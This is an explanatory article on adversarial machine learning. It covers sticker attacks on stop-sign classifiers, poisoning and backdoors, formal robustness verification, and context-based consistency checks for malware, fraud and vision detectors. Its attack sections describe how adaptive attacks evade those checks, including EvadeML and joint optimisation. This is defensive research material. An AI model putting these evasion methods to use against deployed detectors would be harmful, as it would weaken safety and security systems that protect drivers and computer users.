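# Defending machine-learning models with contextual information, and formally verifying models used for security

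## The attacks, and what context and formal proof can contribute

Machine-learning models now do a good deal of security work, such as detecting malware, flagging suspicious network traffic and reading road signs for cars. These models learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules, so an attacker can make them fail by crafting an input that they get wrong or by corrupting the examples they learn from. Adversarial machine learning is the study of these attacks and the defences against them. One defence is to compare the model's answer with other evidence about the same input, such as the surrounding scene, a second sensor or a record of where the data came from. Another is to prove mathematically that no alteration of a specified kind will change the answer.

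### A stop sign that reads as a speed limit

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign in a pattern that looks like graffiti. A driver would still recognise the stop sign, but the researchers' classifier labelled it "Speed Limit 45".

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. The classes here are the 17 most common signs in an American collection of road-sign pictures. During training, a program uses pictures with known labels to adjust the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, until most of its answers match the labels. This classifier was right on 91% of its test pictures. It computes a score for every class and answers with the highest-scoring one, so an attacker only has to raise one score above another.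 Seen straight on from five feet, the stickered sign scored 0.64 as Speed Limit 45, and the runner-up, Lane Ends, scored 0.11. From 15 degrees to the side, the scores were much closer, 0.39 for Speed Limit 45 and 0.30 for Stop, but the answer was the same.

The researchers used an optimisation program to design the stickers. They gave it photographs of the sign from many distances and angles, along with cropped, brightened or distorted copies. The program repeatedly adjusted one pattern to raise the speed-limit score across all the pictures at once. A mask confined the pattern to sticker-shaped areas on the sign, and a penalty steered it away from colours that a printer cannot reproduce. The stickers worked from all 15 test positions, between 5 and 40 feet away. In video filmed from a moving car, they worked in 84.8% of the sampled frames, while the classifier labelled a clean sign correctly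 in every frame.

Those figures come from conditions that favoured the attack. The researchers had built the classifier themselves, and they cropped the sign out of each picture by hand. With a partly random crop, the share of pictures classified as Speed Limit 45 fell to about 70%. Real cars have been even harder to attack. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested published attacks meant to make signs go undetected, including the sticker method, on four car models from best-selling brands. Of 30 combinations of sign, attack and car, 28 had no effect. But an attack succeeded every time against certain functions of certain cars, so the low average success rate does not mean that every car is safe.

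### Evasion, poisoning and what the attacker knows

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out the terms that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) currently uses. The stickered sign is an adversarial example, an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model gives a wrong output. Making one is an evasion attack, in which the attacker changes only the input to an already trained model.

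A poisoning attack happens earlier and corrupts the training data. An attacker might add mislabelled stop signs to the classifier's training set. Malware detectors are clearly exposed, because anyone can submit files to the threat-intelligence platforms that supply training data. NIST's definition of poisoning also includes tampering directly with a model's parameters. The idea can also be extended to reference data that a trained model looks up as it runs, such as a stored map of road signs.

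Some poisoning attacks plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Suppose the attacker adds training pictures of stop signs with a small yellow square in one corner, all labelled as speed limits. The classifier learns to connect the square with the speed-limit label. It passes ordinary tests because the test pictures contain no yellow squares, but it misreads a real stop sign when the attacker sticks a yellow square on it. The attacker has to alter both the training data and the input.

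Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows the model's structure and parameters, as Eykholt and colleagues did. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals and may only be able to send it inputs and see its outputs, but that is often enough for an attack. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, and an attacker can also build a substitute model, develop an attack on it, and use that attack against the real one. Grey-box attackers fall in between. Researchers assume a white-box attacker to test a defence against the worst case. A threat model specifies what the attacker knows, can change and wants, and a claim that a defence works means little without one.

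### How far known defences go

On defences the NIST taxonomy makes sober reading. Many of them are empirical: people adopt them because they seem to work, and a new attack can undo them. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner got past ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. Florian Tramèr and colleagues later broke 13 defences using adaptive attacks, which are attacks designed by someone who knows the defence and tries to defeat it together with the model. Vassilev and colleagues name three approaches that have held up better:

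- adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples with correct labels to the training data;
- randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the commonest answer;
- formal verification, which proves statements about the model.

Adversarial training and smoothing reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs. Formal verification is slow, scales poorly to large models and handles only some of the operations that models use. Formal methods have a long history in avionics and cryptography, but engineers in those fields use them mainly where regulation requires it. Poisoning is no easier to defend against. For poisoning attacks aimed at a few chosen inputs, the recommended measures include ordinary access control and records of a dataset's origin.

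The taxonomy includes a result by Tramèr, who showed that detecting adversarial examples is equivalent to classifying them correctly, a problem nobody has solved. A detector that examines the same altered pixels as the classifier starts with no advantage over it. The obvious remedy is to give the detector information that the attacker has not altered.

### Checking the sign against its surroundings

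Context is evidence about an input beyond the part that the model is judging. For a road sign it includes the rest of the scene, earlier video frames, a map, or another sensor. A consistency check raises an alarm when the model's output disagrees with that evidence. The stickered sign stands at a crossing, perhaps with a white line painted across the lane in front of it. A 45 mph limit does not belong there, so the check objects. (Detectors that learn which objects normally appear together automate this kind of judgement.)

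The check does not need a description of the attack. It would flag a printed poster, a beam of projected light or a yellow square that triggers a backdoor, because all of them produce the same implausible answer. This is a major advantage because new attacks have regularly defeated defences built around old ones.

A context check can also miss an attack. In the stop sign experiment, Eykholt and colleagues tried a second set of stickers, shaped like scrawled words, and from one position the classifier's top answer was Yield, with a score of 0.21 against 0.20 for Stop. A yield sign suits a crossing as well as a stop sign does, so a check on whether the sign suits the place would pass it. The check can raise false alarms too, since road crews sometimes put a speed limit sign close to a junction.

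Context can even help the attacker. Wang and colleagues found that commercial cars commonly remember a detected sign and its position until they have driven past it. They think this memory is one major reason why so many attacks failed, because an attacker who wants to hide a sign has to succeed at every moment when the car might otherwise detect it. But the same memory makes it easier to get the car to register a sign that does not exist, because the attack only has to succeed once for the car to remember the false sign.

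Feeding more evidence into the model also does little to help unless the defender deliberately uses the redundant information. Vassilev and colleagues report that models that combine several types of input, such as images and text, can still fail when an attacker alters only one of them.

### Proving that small changes do not matter

A proof starts from a property, a precise statement about a model's outputs over a set of inputs. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe a property as a pre-condition, which fixes the inputs, and a post-condition, which the outputs must meet. For the stop sign, the pre-condition could cover every picture that differs only slightly from a given clean photograph. These pictures form the perturbation set, the altered inputs that a defence or proof takes into account. The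 post-condition is that the top class remains Stop.

This particular property is local robustness. In the form that Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, use, with changes measured pixel by pixel, it reads:

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, and for every class i: f_c(x′) − f_i(x′) ≥ 0

Here x is the original picture, x′ an altered one, f_i(x′) the score of class i, and c the class that the model gives to x. ‖x′ − x‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value, and ε is the limit on it. The property holds if no change within that limit makes another class score higher than c. The stickered sign at 15 degrees had a Stop score of 0.30 and a speed-limit score of 0.39, a difference of −0.09. If the perturbation set contained that picture, the picture would be a counterexample and the property would be false. The formula does not include the correct answer,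 so a model that mistakes a clean stop sign for a speed-limit sign can still be locally robust around that mistake.

Testing cannot settle such a property. A colour picture of 64 by 64 pixels holds 12,288 values, and if each can move up to 15 steps in either direction, the number of possible pictures has more than 18,000 digits. A verifier is a program that checks the whole set at once by computing limits on the scores and splitting hard cases into easier ones. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) lists three possible outcomes: the verifier proves the property, finds a counterexample, or reaches no conclusion.

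A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it can prove or disprove every property it is given. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "no conclusion" is sound. A program that searches for attacks and declares the model robust when it finds none is not sound, however long it searches, because it may have missed one.

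When a proof succeeds for one input, the prediction carries a certificate, a guarantee of how much change to the input it withstands. The survey *SoK* (2020) separates methods whose guarantee is certain from those whose guarantee holds with a stated probability. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly and with a certificate of a given size. It falls quickly as that size grows. Ladner and colleagues list a network, trained for certification, that labels 83.54% of small test photographs correctly and has a certified accuracy of 66.04% for changes of up to 2 steps on the 255-step brightness scale. For changes of up to 8 steps, a network of the same design labels 57.19% correctly and has a certified accuracy of 35.49%.

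The same competition includes a road-sign task, but the changes it considers are much smaller than those a sticker makes. Its proposers took three networks that recognise German signs, three photographs for each, and limits of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15 steps per pixel value. This gives 45 properties to prove, with eight minutes of computing allowed for each. The largest limit is about 6% of the brightness scale, while a white sticker on red paint shifts some of the values beneath it by something like 200 steps. The stickered sign therefore lies outside every one of the perturbation sets, and the stickers would still work even if a verifier proved all 45 properties. A defender can ask for a different set, such as one that allows large changes to a few pixels, but has to think of it beforehand.

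A consistency check covers attacks that nobody listed but offers no guarantee, while a proof offers one only for the listed changes, so each can catch attacks that the other misses. Faint noise that turns Stop into Yield would pass the check on the crossing, but a proof of local robustness rules it out. The check would catch the stickers, which the proof does not cover. How much this matters in practice depends on what attackers do, and the evidence suggests that they seldom keep their changes within simple mathematical limits. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, in which researchers picked out 100 adversarial examples from 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used cropping, masking and blurring, with no sign of optimisation.

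### The research agendas, then and now

Both lines of work answer earlier calls from US research planners. NITRD, the programme that coordinates federal research on networking and information technology, called for research to "defend models from adversarial inputs" and to verify their robustness in *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity* (2020), its report of a federal workshop in June 2019. Around the same time, Ben Buchanan wrote *A National Security Research Agenda for Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* for CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. One of the agenda's four parts is adversarial learning, meaning the weaknesses of machine-learning systems and of the data they depend on.

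Researchers started the verification competition in 2020 and have held it every year since. Ladner and colleagues list 13 tools for 2026, nearly all from universities, in the United States, Germany, France, Britain, Australia and India. A team led from the University of Illinois took first place. Companies have supplied some of the test problems, including one from Collins Aerospace, which wants evidence that would satisfy aviation regulators.

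The wider research agenda is still under discussion. The National Academies' *Securing AI Systems* (2026) is the programme of a two-day meeting in April 2026, which the National Science Foundation requested to set research priorities. Kathleen Fisher, head of the British research agency ARIA, spoke first after the welcome, on the convergence of AI, cybersecurity and formal methods. Bo Li, who helped develop the stop sign attack, was on the threat models panel.

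## Choosing context that the attacker does not control

The stop sign check works because an attacker who puts stickers on the sign does not also move the crossing. Other evidence is easier to tamper with. A malware author can rename a file in a second, which makes a check that relies on file names useless. The first step in building a consistency check is therefore to work out how hard it would be for an attacker to change each piece of evidence.

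### Ranking evidence by the cost of forging it

The work has four steps:

1. List everything the defender can record about an input, including what the model already reads.
2. For each item, write down what an attacker would have to do, pay or give up to make it look harmless. The answer depends on the threat model, because a change that is free for someone already inside a computer may be impossible for someone sending an email.
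3. Measure how well each item separates malicious inputs from harmless ones. Do this at a false alarm rate (the share of harmless inputs that the detector flags) that the people handling the alarms can live with.
4. Keep the items that are both costly to forge and informative. An informative item that is cheap to forge can still move a file up the queue for inspection, but it should not be able to clear one.

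Some of the table's figures for a Windows malware detector come from two studies. Kyadige, Rudd and Berlin (2019), in *Learning from Context*, trained detectors on the contents and paths of about nine million files from the computers of a security company's customers. Kaya, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem*, tested detectors that monitor what a program does. The table also covers the parent process, which is the program that started the one being checked, and the signing certificate, which lets a publisher sign a file digitally. This certificate is unrelated to those that verifiers produce. The entries for the parent process and signing certificate are judgements based on how Windows works.

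| Evidence | What the attacker must do to make it look harmless | How much it reveals | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| File contents | Add or rearrange bytes without breaking the program | 54.7% of malware caught at 0.1% false alarms (Kyadige and colleagues) | Keep as the model's main input |
| File path | Choose another name or folder, at almost no cost | 52.2% caught at 0.1% false alarms (Kyadige and colleagues) | Let it raise suspicion, never clear a file |
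| Parent process | Start through a trusted program, or name a false parent; easy once the attacker's code is running | A lot in a few cases, such as a word processor that opens a command shell | Keep, above all for the first program in an attack |
| Signing certificate | Steal or buy a publisher's signing key, and lose it on discovery | A trusted signature points to a harmless file; a missing one means little | Keep, and check for revoked keys |
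| Behaviour when run | Delay the harmful actions or give them up | About 49% caught at 1% false alarms on real computers (Kaya and colleagues) | Keep, but record it on real computers |

The percentages in the last row are not comparable with those above it, because the false alarm rate is ten times higher than in the other rows and the malware in that test had already evaded a commercial product's earlier checks.

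A program's behaviour should be the hardest evidence to forge, since ransomware has to encrypt files to work, but the difficulty depends on where the behaviour is recorded. Most researchers run files in a sandbox, an isolated computer set up for observation. Kaya and colleagues cite estimates that 40 to 80% of malware tries to evade sandboxes, for instance by staying inactive when it detects one. Detectors that caught about 95% of malware in sandbox recordings caught only about 17% on real computers, at the same 1% false alarm rate. This was partly because the models had learned to treat a very short recording as a sign of malware. That works in a sandbox, where evasive malware stops early, but not on a victim's computer, where the same program keeps running. Training on recordings from real computers raised detection to 49%, and the best of the researchers' improvements raised it to 52%.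 Recordings from real computers are harder to falsify, but they are available only once the program is running and may already have done its damage.

### Altered malware still has to run

An attacker can change any pixel of a picture and still have a picture, but changing a program's bytes at random will usually make it crash. This constrains attackers, but they can still make some changes safely. Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026), in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, list changes that leave a Windows program working: extending its headers, adding new sections, filling the unused gaps between sections and appending bytes at the end. If a detector gives weight to those regions, an attacker can write part of its evidence without breaking the program.

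A detector first turns a file into features, which are numbers that describe properties such as the file's size or whether it contains a certain object. Much research on defences considers only feature-space attacks, which change those numbers directly. A realizable attack changes the file itself, which must still do its harm.

Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, explain why the two can come apart. Adding an object to a PDF makes the file bigger, so a feature-space attack that adds the object and also shrinks the file describes a change that nobody may be able to make. The size of a change is a poor guide to its cost as well. Padding a file with instructions that do nothing can move the features a long way without affecting the malware, while removing a single JavaScript tag may disable it.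 In their feature-space attack, the attacker looks for the feature list x that minimises

f(x) + λ · Σ (xᵢ − mᵢ)²

Here m is the feature list of the original malicious file, f(x) is the detector's suspicion score, and λ sets the penalty for a change. When every feature is 0 or 1, the sum counts the features that have changed. With λ at 0.005, one of the values used in the experiments, flipping a feature helps the attacker whenever it lowers the score by more than 0.005. The formula does not account for whether a working file could have the resulting features.

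### The PDF malware experiments

At a workshop, Yevgeniy Vorobeychik of Washington University discussed whether training a detector against this convenient but unrealistic attack protects it from real ones. The National Academies published the proceedings as *Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Cybersecurity* (2019). The full results are in the paper by Tong, Vorobeychik and colleagues.

They used four detectors of malicious PDFs. SL2013 and its successor Hidost analyze a file's structure, the chains of references that connect its objects. The other two are versions of PDFRate, which analyzes content and metadata such as keywords and file size. One version uses numerical values, and the other only records whether each value is zero.

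The black-box attack, EvadeML, randomly inserts, deletes and swaps objects in a malicious PDF. It runs each variant in a sandbox to see whether the malware still works, favours those the detector scores as most harmless, and alters them again, for up to 20 generations of 48 variants.

The researchers compared detectors with no extra training, detectors retrained on EvadeML's output, and detectors retrained on feature-space attacks. The retraining was adversarial training in repeated rounds, with each round attacking the newly trained detector. The figures below are the share of 100 malicious test files for which EvadeML failed to find a working evasion.

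| Detector | No extra training | Retrained on feature-space attacks | The same, with conserved features fixed | Retrained on EvadeML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16% | 62% | 87% | 96% |
| Hidost | 2% | 70% | 100% | 98% |
| PDFRate, numerical | 2% | 100% | not applicable | 96% |
| PDFRate, zero or not | 100% | 100% | 100% | none needed |

Feature-space training was enough for PDFRate but left both structural detectors open to about a third of the attacks. The fourth column shows the results of a fix based on conserved features, which an attacker cannot change individually without breaking the malware. One example is the reference to a script that runs when the file opens. Tong and colleagues found 8 conserved features among SL2013's 6,087, 7 among Hidost's 961 and 4 among PDFRate's 135. They then ran the same feature-space attack with those features held fixed. (The workshop proceedings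 give the SL2013 result as 90% instead of 87%.) A list of conserved features also helps in stating a property to prove about a malware detector, because it identifies features that the perturbation set can hold fixed.

When the researchers used a standard statistical method to cut SL2013 down to its eight most useful features, only three of the eight were conserved. Strong statistical signals often reflect what the paper calls attacker "laziness". For example, malware authors may not bother to fill in a PDF's author field, but they could easily start. The procedure therefore measures how hard a feature is for an attacker to change separately from how informative it is.

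Choosing features that are hard for the attacker to change is not enough either. A version of SL2013 that used only its eight conserved features withstood every EvadeML attack. But at a false alarm rate of 4%, already far too high for a busy mail server, it missed 11% of ordinary malicious PDFs.

Other attacks exposed a weakness in the last column of the table. MalGAN, which adds features typical of harmless files, defeated most of the EvadeML-trained detectors every time, while those trained with conserved features caught all of its variants. (The researchers generated these variants as feature lists without building the PDFs, because they considered additions easy to make.) Another attack wrote telltale names such as "JavaScript" in hexadecimal code, which a PDF reader can decode but PDFRate's feature extractor could not. A detector that used only conserved features failed completely, because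 the extractor missed them even though they were still in the file. Retraining with conserved features alongside the others still gave 98%.

Later work has extended the idea to other files. *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) argues for attacking real programs instead of features, and describes a system that searches for changes that would fool a detector of malicious behaviour, then retrains the detector on them. Applied to a model from a commercial antivirus product, the system gave near-perfect robustness with no loss on unaltered files. The guarantee is probabilistic and covers "well-defined adversaries", so it does not extend to attackers who use methods outside that definition.

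Attackers can also prevent useful evidence from being collected. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attack on Gmail, where malware detection depends on first identifying a file's type. The attacker alters a malicious file so that it goes to the wrong scanner, though the right one would have caught it. The layered detector that Ponte and colleagues built has a similar weakness. It runs a program in a sandbox only if an earlier check of its contents is inconclusive, so malware that this check confidently classifies as harmless never has its behaviour examined. They found that this filtering saves computing time but gives attackers more opportunity to evade detection, and that attackers who know more about the system evade it more often. Their attacks targeted only the signature and contents checks, because no effective tools existed for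 attacking the behavioural one.

### What file paths add

A file path is poor evidence by the ranking above, but it improves detection considerably on ordinary data. When Kyadige and colleagues gave their model the path as well as the contents, detection rose from 54.7% to 69.3% at a false alarm rate of 0.1%, and from 33.9% to 55.8% at 0.01%. The test files all appeared after the training period. One family of Trojans always installed itself as "app.exe" in a temporary folder with a random nine-digit name. The model that used only the contents caught 152 of the 969 examples in the test set, and adding the path caught another 575.

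Whoever wrote that Trojan could undo the gain by changing one line of code. Adding the path can also make a model miss malware it would otherwise detect. In one comparison of the two models at a 0.1% false-alarm rate, adding the path produced 3,601 extra detections but 1,799 new misses. Some of the misses were malicious files whose names contained words like "payroll" or "time sheet", which the model had mostly seen on harmless files. Nobody had chosen those names to fool this model. An attacker who did would presumably evade it more often, but the study did not test this.

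It is less clear whether a file's name adds anything to a thorough analysis of its contents. *Would a File by Any Other Name Seem as Malicious?* (Nguyen, Raff and Sant-Miller, 2019) used file names without folders. A detector that saw only the names had an AUC of about 0.985. (AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random malicious input as more suspicious than a random harmless one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) But adding names to a rich set of content features lowered the model's F1 score, which combines missed malware and false alarms, from 0.99 to 0.97. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the path helped in the earlier study because it restored information that the study's cruder content features had lost. They also call a detector based on file names "very easy to evade" and recommend it mainly for deciding which files to examine first.

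*Quo Vadis* (Trizna, 2022) gives some reason to doubt that explanation, because it used the richer type of content features and the path still helped. A full path may carry more information than a name, and the files that Nguyen and colleagues used were so easy to classify that there was little left to gain. Trizna combined contents, path and behaviour, recording the behaviour in an emulator, a program that imitates Windows. At 100 false alarms per 100,000 harmless files, contents alone detected 56.86% of malware, path alone 33.31%, behaviour alone 33.89%, and all three together 86.28%.

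At one false alarm per 100,000 harmless files, path and behaviour detected 33.31% and 10.24% of malware separately but 77.36% together. Combining them helps because one harmless program may make a suspicious series of system calls and another may sit in a suspicious folder, but few do both. The test set had only 10,000 harmless files, so the stated rate means that none of them raised a false alarm, and the true rate could still be around 30 per 100,000. The same pair detected 97.25% of malware from the training period, so detection fell by about 20 points in three months.

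Trizna did not test the combination under attack either. That test matters because, if an alarm depends on a folder appearing together with a series of calls, the attacker only has to change the folder to avoid it. Malware can also recognise an emulator, and emulation failed for 37% of the later test files because of memory errors, unsupported functions and deliberate countermeasures.

### When the attacker chooses the neighbourhood

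Evidence that belongs to other people looks safer, because the attacker cannot edit it. Bayram and Cordy (2026), in *Feature-Context Consistency*, use such evidence to build a detector for networks of accounts. The detector compares each account's features with the average features of its neighbours, the accounts it deals with. Honest accounts tend to resemble their neighbours in consistent ways, but newly created fraudulent accounts usually do not. Bayram and Cordy assume that attackers can set their own features and links but cannot alter existing accounts.

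The detector is a small neural network trained only on accounts presumed honest. Its score measures how much better an account fits the learned pattern once the network also sees the neighbours:

score = Σⱼ [s(aⱼ + cⱼ) − s(aⱼ)], where s(z) = ln(1 + eᶻ)

For each unit j of the network, aⱼ comes from the account's own features and cⱼ from its neighbours. A typical honest wallet in the Ethereum data has an average cⱼ of 7.36, which would add about 6.7 to the score if aⱼ were 0. An injected attacker's average of 0.55 would add about 0.3. Over all 256 units, the honest wallet's actual score was 1,046 and the attacker's was 28. A score below the threshold raises an alarm, and the threshold is set to flag 5% of honest accounts.

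Against simple attacks this works very well. Even when attackers linked themselves to the ten best-connected honest accounts, the detector caught 96.8% of them in XBlock, a set of about 153,000 Ethereum wallets, and 88.2% in a set of about 11,000 Reddit users. Bayram and Cordy then moved the attackers' context in steps from the kind that gives them away to the kind that hides them best:

| Dataset | Most revealing context | Halfway | Best camouflage | Share of camouflage at which detection falls below half |
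|---|---|---|---|---|
| XBlock | 66% caught | 56% | 4% | 0.56 |
| Reddit | 100% caught | 63% | 11% | 0.58 |

On XBlock, the best camouflage for an attacker is the average neighbourhood of honest wallets. On Reddit, it is the neighbourhood that banned users already had, which was slightly more coherent than that of honest users.

The blends are also numbers fed straight into the detector, so this is a feature-space attack. It does not show that an attacker could find links that produce those blends, or what the links would cost. The Reddit end point is harder to dismiss, because it uses neighbourhoods that real banned users had acquired. In a separate test on existing fraudulent accounts with their real neighbourhoods, the AUC was 0.84 on XBlock and 0.54 on Reddit, which is close to guessing. The attackers could not edit their neighbours but could choose them, and an entry in the cost column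 has to account for both.

Fake reviews on Yelp have the same problem, since reviews from organised fraud groups fit their neighbourhoods slightly better than honest reviews do. The AUC fell to between 0.75 and 0.79 on three of the four attacks. White-box attackers who could adjust features and context together lowered the AUC to 0.66 on XBlock and 0.07 on Reddit at the largest change tested.

Bayram and Cordy suggest using the score to cancel another detector's alarm when the flagged account fits its neighbourhood. On the Yelp data, this removed 88 to 94% of the false alarms that various detectors produced as user behaviour changed. But that figure covers only false alarms, and the method could also cancel a correct alarm if a fraudster has a convincing neighbourhood.

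## Checking images, video and sensor data for inconsistency

The value of a consistency check on images depends on how much of the picture, and how many of the sensors, the attacker can tamper with. An object and its background reach the model through the same camera, so an attacker who alters the object may be able to alter the background too. Fraudsters in a payment network, by contrast, can choose their neighbours but cannot alter them.

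### Whether an object fits its scene

SCEME automates the judgement that a speed limit sign does not belong at a crossing. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Connecting the Dots*, built it around Faster R-CNN, an object detector that works in two stages. The first stage marks out regions of the picture that may contain an object. The second gives each region a class or labels it as background. SCEME leaves this detector unchanged and adds four steps:

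1. It builds a graph in which every region is linked to every other region and to one extra point that stands for the whole scene.
2. It updates each region's description, a list of 4,096 numbers that the detector computed from the pixels, with information from the other regions and the scene. Learned "gates" control how much of the old description to keep and how much new information to let in.
3. It assembles a context profile for the region, made up of its description and four lists of gate values, 20,480 numbers in all.
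4. It passes the profile to an autoencoder trained for the class that the detector chose. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it, which works well only for inputs like those it was trained on. A large rebuilding error raises the alarm.

The graph can capture four kinds of context. Several regions usually cover the same object and should get the same label. Certain objects tend to appear together, in typical positions and sizes. Objects also tend to appear against certain backgrounds, and in certain scenes as a whole. To make the network use this context, Li and colleagues randomly blanked out parts of each region's own description during training. They needed no attacked images because each autoencoder learns only what is normal for its class.

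Suppose stickers make the model classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign. The profile then goes to the speed-limit autoencoder. Few of that autoencoder's training examples had a stop line and a zebra crossing around the sign, so the reconstruction error should be large.

Li and colleagues tested SCEME on two large photograph collections, PASCAL VOC and MS COCO. The attacks tried to change an object's class, hide an object or make one appear, using either faint noise or sticker patterns. AUC was above 0.95 in nine of the 12 tests, and the lowest was 0.869. The researchers added the stickers to the photographs digitally, so these results do not cover the effects of printing or changes in lighting.

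Context explains only part of this success. A version of SCEME whose autoencoders received the region descriptions without the gate values had AUCs between 0.810 and 0.976, at most about 0.08 below the full system. (Even those descriptions contain some context, because the detector computes them from a wide area of the picture.) The difference was larger when the researchers allowed few false alarms. They altered 1,000 pictures of stop signs so that the detector misread every one, and measured how many each version caught:

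| Share of clean regions flagged | Without gate values | Full SCEME |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 33% | 54% |
| 1% | 64% | 74% |
| 10% | 91% | 93% |

The false alarm rates in this table are per region, and one picture contains many regions. If a clean picture had 100 regions and their errors were independent, a rate of 0.1% would cause at least one false alarm in about 10% of clean pictures, and a rate of 1% would do so in about 63%. An alarm can also flag the wrong region. In one picture, noise made the detector label a horse as a bird, and SCEME flagged an unaltered person nearby because the person's context had changed.

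### Fooling the detector and the check together

All of those attacks targeted only the detector. Several of the same researchers at the University of California, Riverside, then designed an adaptive attack, described in *ADC* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2022). It uses joint optimisation, in which a program searches for one alteration that both produces the wrong answer and keeps the rebuilding errors low across the picture. The program could not change any pixel value by more than 10 steps.

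The table shows how often the attacks worked. "Full success" means that an attack fooled the detector and also passed the check. Its rate is the product of the two rates that Yin and colleagues report.

| Collection and goal | Ordinary attack: full success | Adaptive attack: fools the detector | Of those, passes the check | Adaptive attack: full success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, wrong class | 19% | 89% | 91% | 80% |
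| VOC, hide an object | 30% | 99% | 87% | 86% |
| VOC, make one appear | 39% | 68% | 96% | 66% |
| COCO, wrong class | 11% | 87% | 84% | 73% |
| COCO, hide an object | 11% | 91% | 76% | 69% |
| COCO, make one appear | 15% | 66% | 86% | 57% |

The researchers set the check to flag 10% of clean pictures, which is already a high false-alarm rate. A lower rate would have let even more attacks through.

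The program often succeeded by making the detector report false context that fitted the new label. When it made the detector label a car as a television, the detector also labelled part of the car park as a table. When it changed a car's label to bicycle, the detector also reported a person on top of it. Keeping the defence's parameters secret did not help much. Attackers who trained their own copies of the detector and the check on different photographs still fully succeeded in 81% of attempts to change an object's class on VOC.

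When the alteration was confined to the target object, the share of attempts that changed the object's class fell from 89% to 67%, and the share that made an object appear fell from 68% to 35%. The attempts that fooled the detector still passed the scene check about as often as before. Success also tended to fall as the number of objects in the picture rose, perhaps because the attacker then has more relationships to keep consistent. So a scene check gives some protection against someone who can only put stickers on a sign, provided many other objects are in view, but very little against someone who can alter the whole image and so forge the surroundings as easily as the object.

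### Whether two models agree about the same picture

Many driving systems analyse each camera image more than once. An object detector draws a box around each object, while an instance segmentation model traces each object's outline. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Monteuuis and Petit, 2026) compares the two models' outputs to detect attacks. The method needs no extra training and no attacked examples.

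The check counts a match when both models find an object with the same label in nearly the same place. "Nearly the same place" means that the overlap between the two boxes makes up more than a set share, such as half, of the area they cover together. If M is the number of matches, and N_det and N_seg are the numbers of objects that the detector and the segmentation model report, then

C_det = M / N_det

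C_seg = M / N_seg

C = 2 · C_det · C_seg / (C_det + C_seg)

The last line is the harmonic mean of the first two, and it simplifies to 2M / (N_det + N_seg). If the detector finds 10 objects on a clean street, the segmentation model finds 8, and 7 of them match, then C_det is 0.70, C_seg is 0.875 and C is 14/18, or 0.78. If an attack makes the detector report 40 objects, most of them imaginary, while the segmentation model reports 9 and only 2 match, C drops to 4/49, or 0.08. Any threshold between the two scores would separate the clean image from the attacked one.

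The Qualcomm researchers paired six detectors with five segmentation models and tested all 30 pairs on 1,000 street pictures. They attacked each of the 11 models in turn, changing pixel values by up to 16 steps. The AUC was above 0.85 for every pair and above 0.95 for most, and the best pairs reached 0.999. Weaker attacks were harder to detect but did less harm. For one detector, attacks limited to one step lowered the usual accuracy score from 30.2 to 28.4 out of 100, while attacks limited to 16 steps lowered it to 0.18.

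The best pairs were closely related models that shared a basic design and the same type of backbone, the part of the network that extracts features from the picture. This is surprising, since one might expect an attack on one model to leave a very different model unharmed. Closely related models agree closely on clean pictures, so their normal score is high. An attack on one also damages the other, but the two then report false objects of different kinds and sizes, in different numbers, so their score falls almost to zero. Dissimilar models agree less on clean pictures, and an attack lowers their score less. One of the segmentation models also reported many false objects on clean pictures, which made the results for its pairs even worse.

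These attacks ruin the model's output for the whole street scene, while a sticker attack has a much smaller effect. If both models detect the same 10 objects but label one sign differently, C is 18/20, or 0.90, which is close to the 0.91 that one of the pairs averaged on clean pictures. On a busy street, a single score for the whole picture can therefore miss the one error that matters. The check is much more sensitive on an empty road. If the sign is the only object in view and one model misses it, there are no matches and the score is zero.

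Chen and colleagues also tried the check on the road. They printed a stop sign with a pattern designed to hide it from the detector and drove towards it from 50 metres away. At 25 and 20 metres, the detector missed the sign but the segmentation model still found it, and the check recorded an alarm. The car logged the alarm but did not pass it to the driving functions, so the trial did not show what the car should do after an alarm. The pattern also targeted only the detector, not the segmentation model.

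An attacker who knows about the check would target both. The researchers tried two versions of this, with the following average scores:

| Pictures | Consistency score C |
|---|---|
| Clean | 0.91 |
| Attack on the detector only | 0.10 |
| Attack on the segmentation model only | 0.06 |
| Attack on both models | 0.34 |
| Attack on both that also rewards agreement | 0.52 |

The last attack left both models almost useless and lowered the check's AUC to 0.95. The two models' accuracy on clean pictures matches that of a dissimilar pair, so the drop from 99.9% does not compare results for a single pair. It is unknown how the closely related pairs would do, but they might be easier to fool together because an alteration made for one already affects the other.

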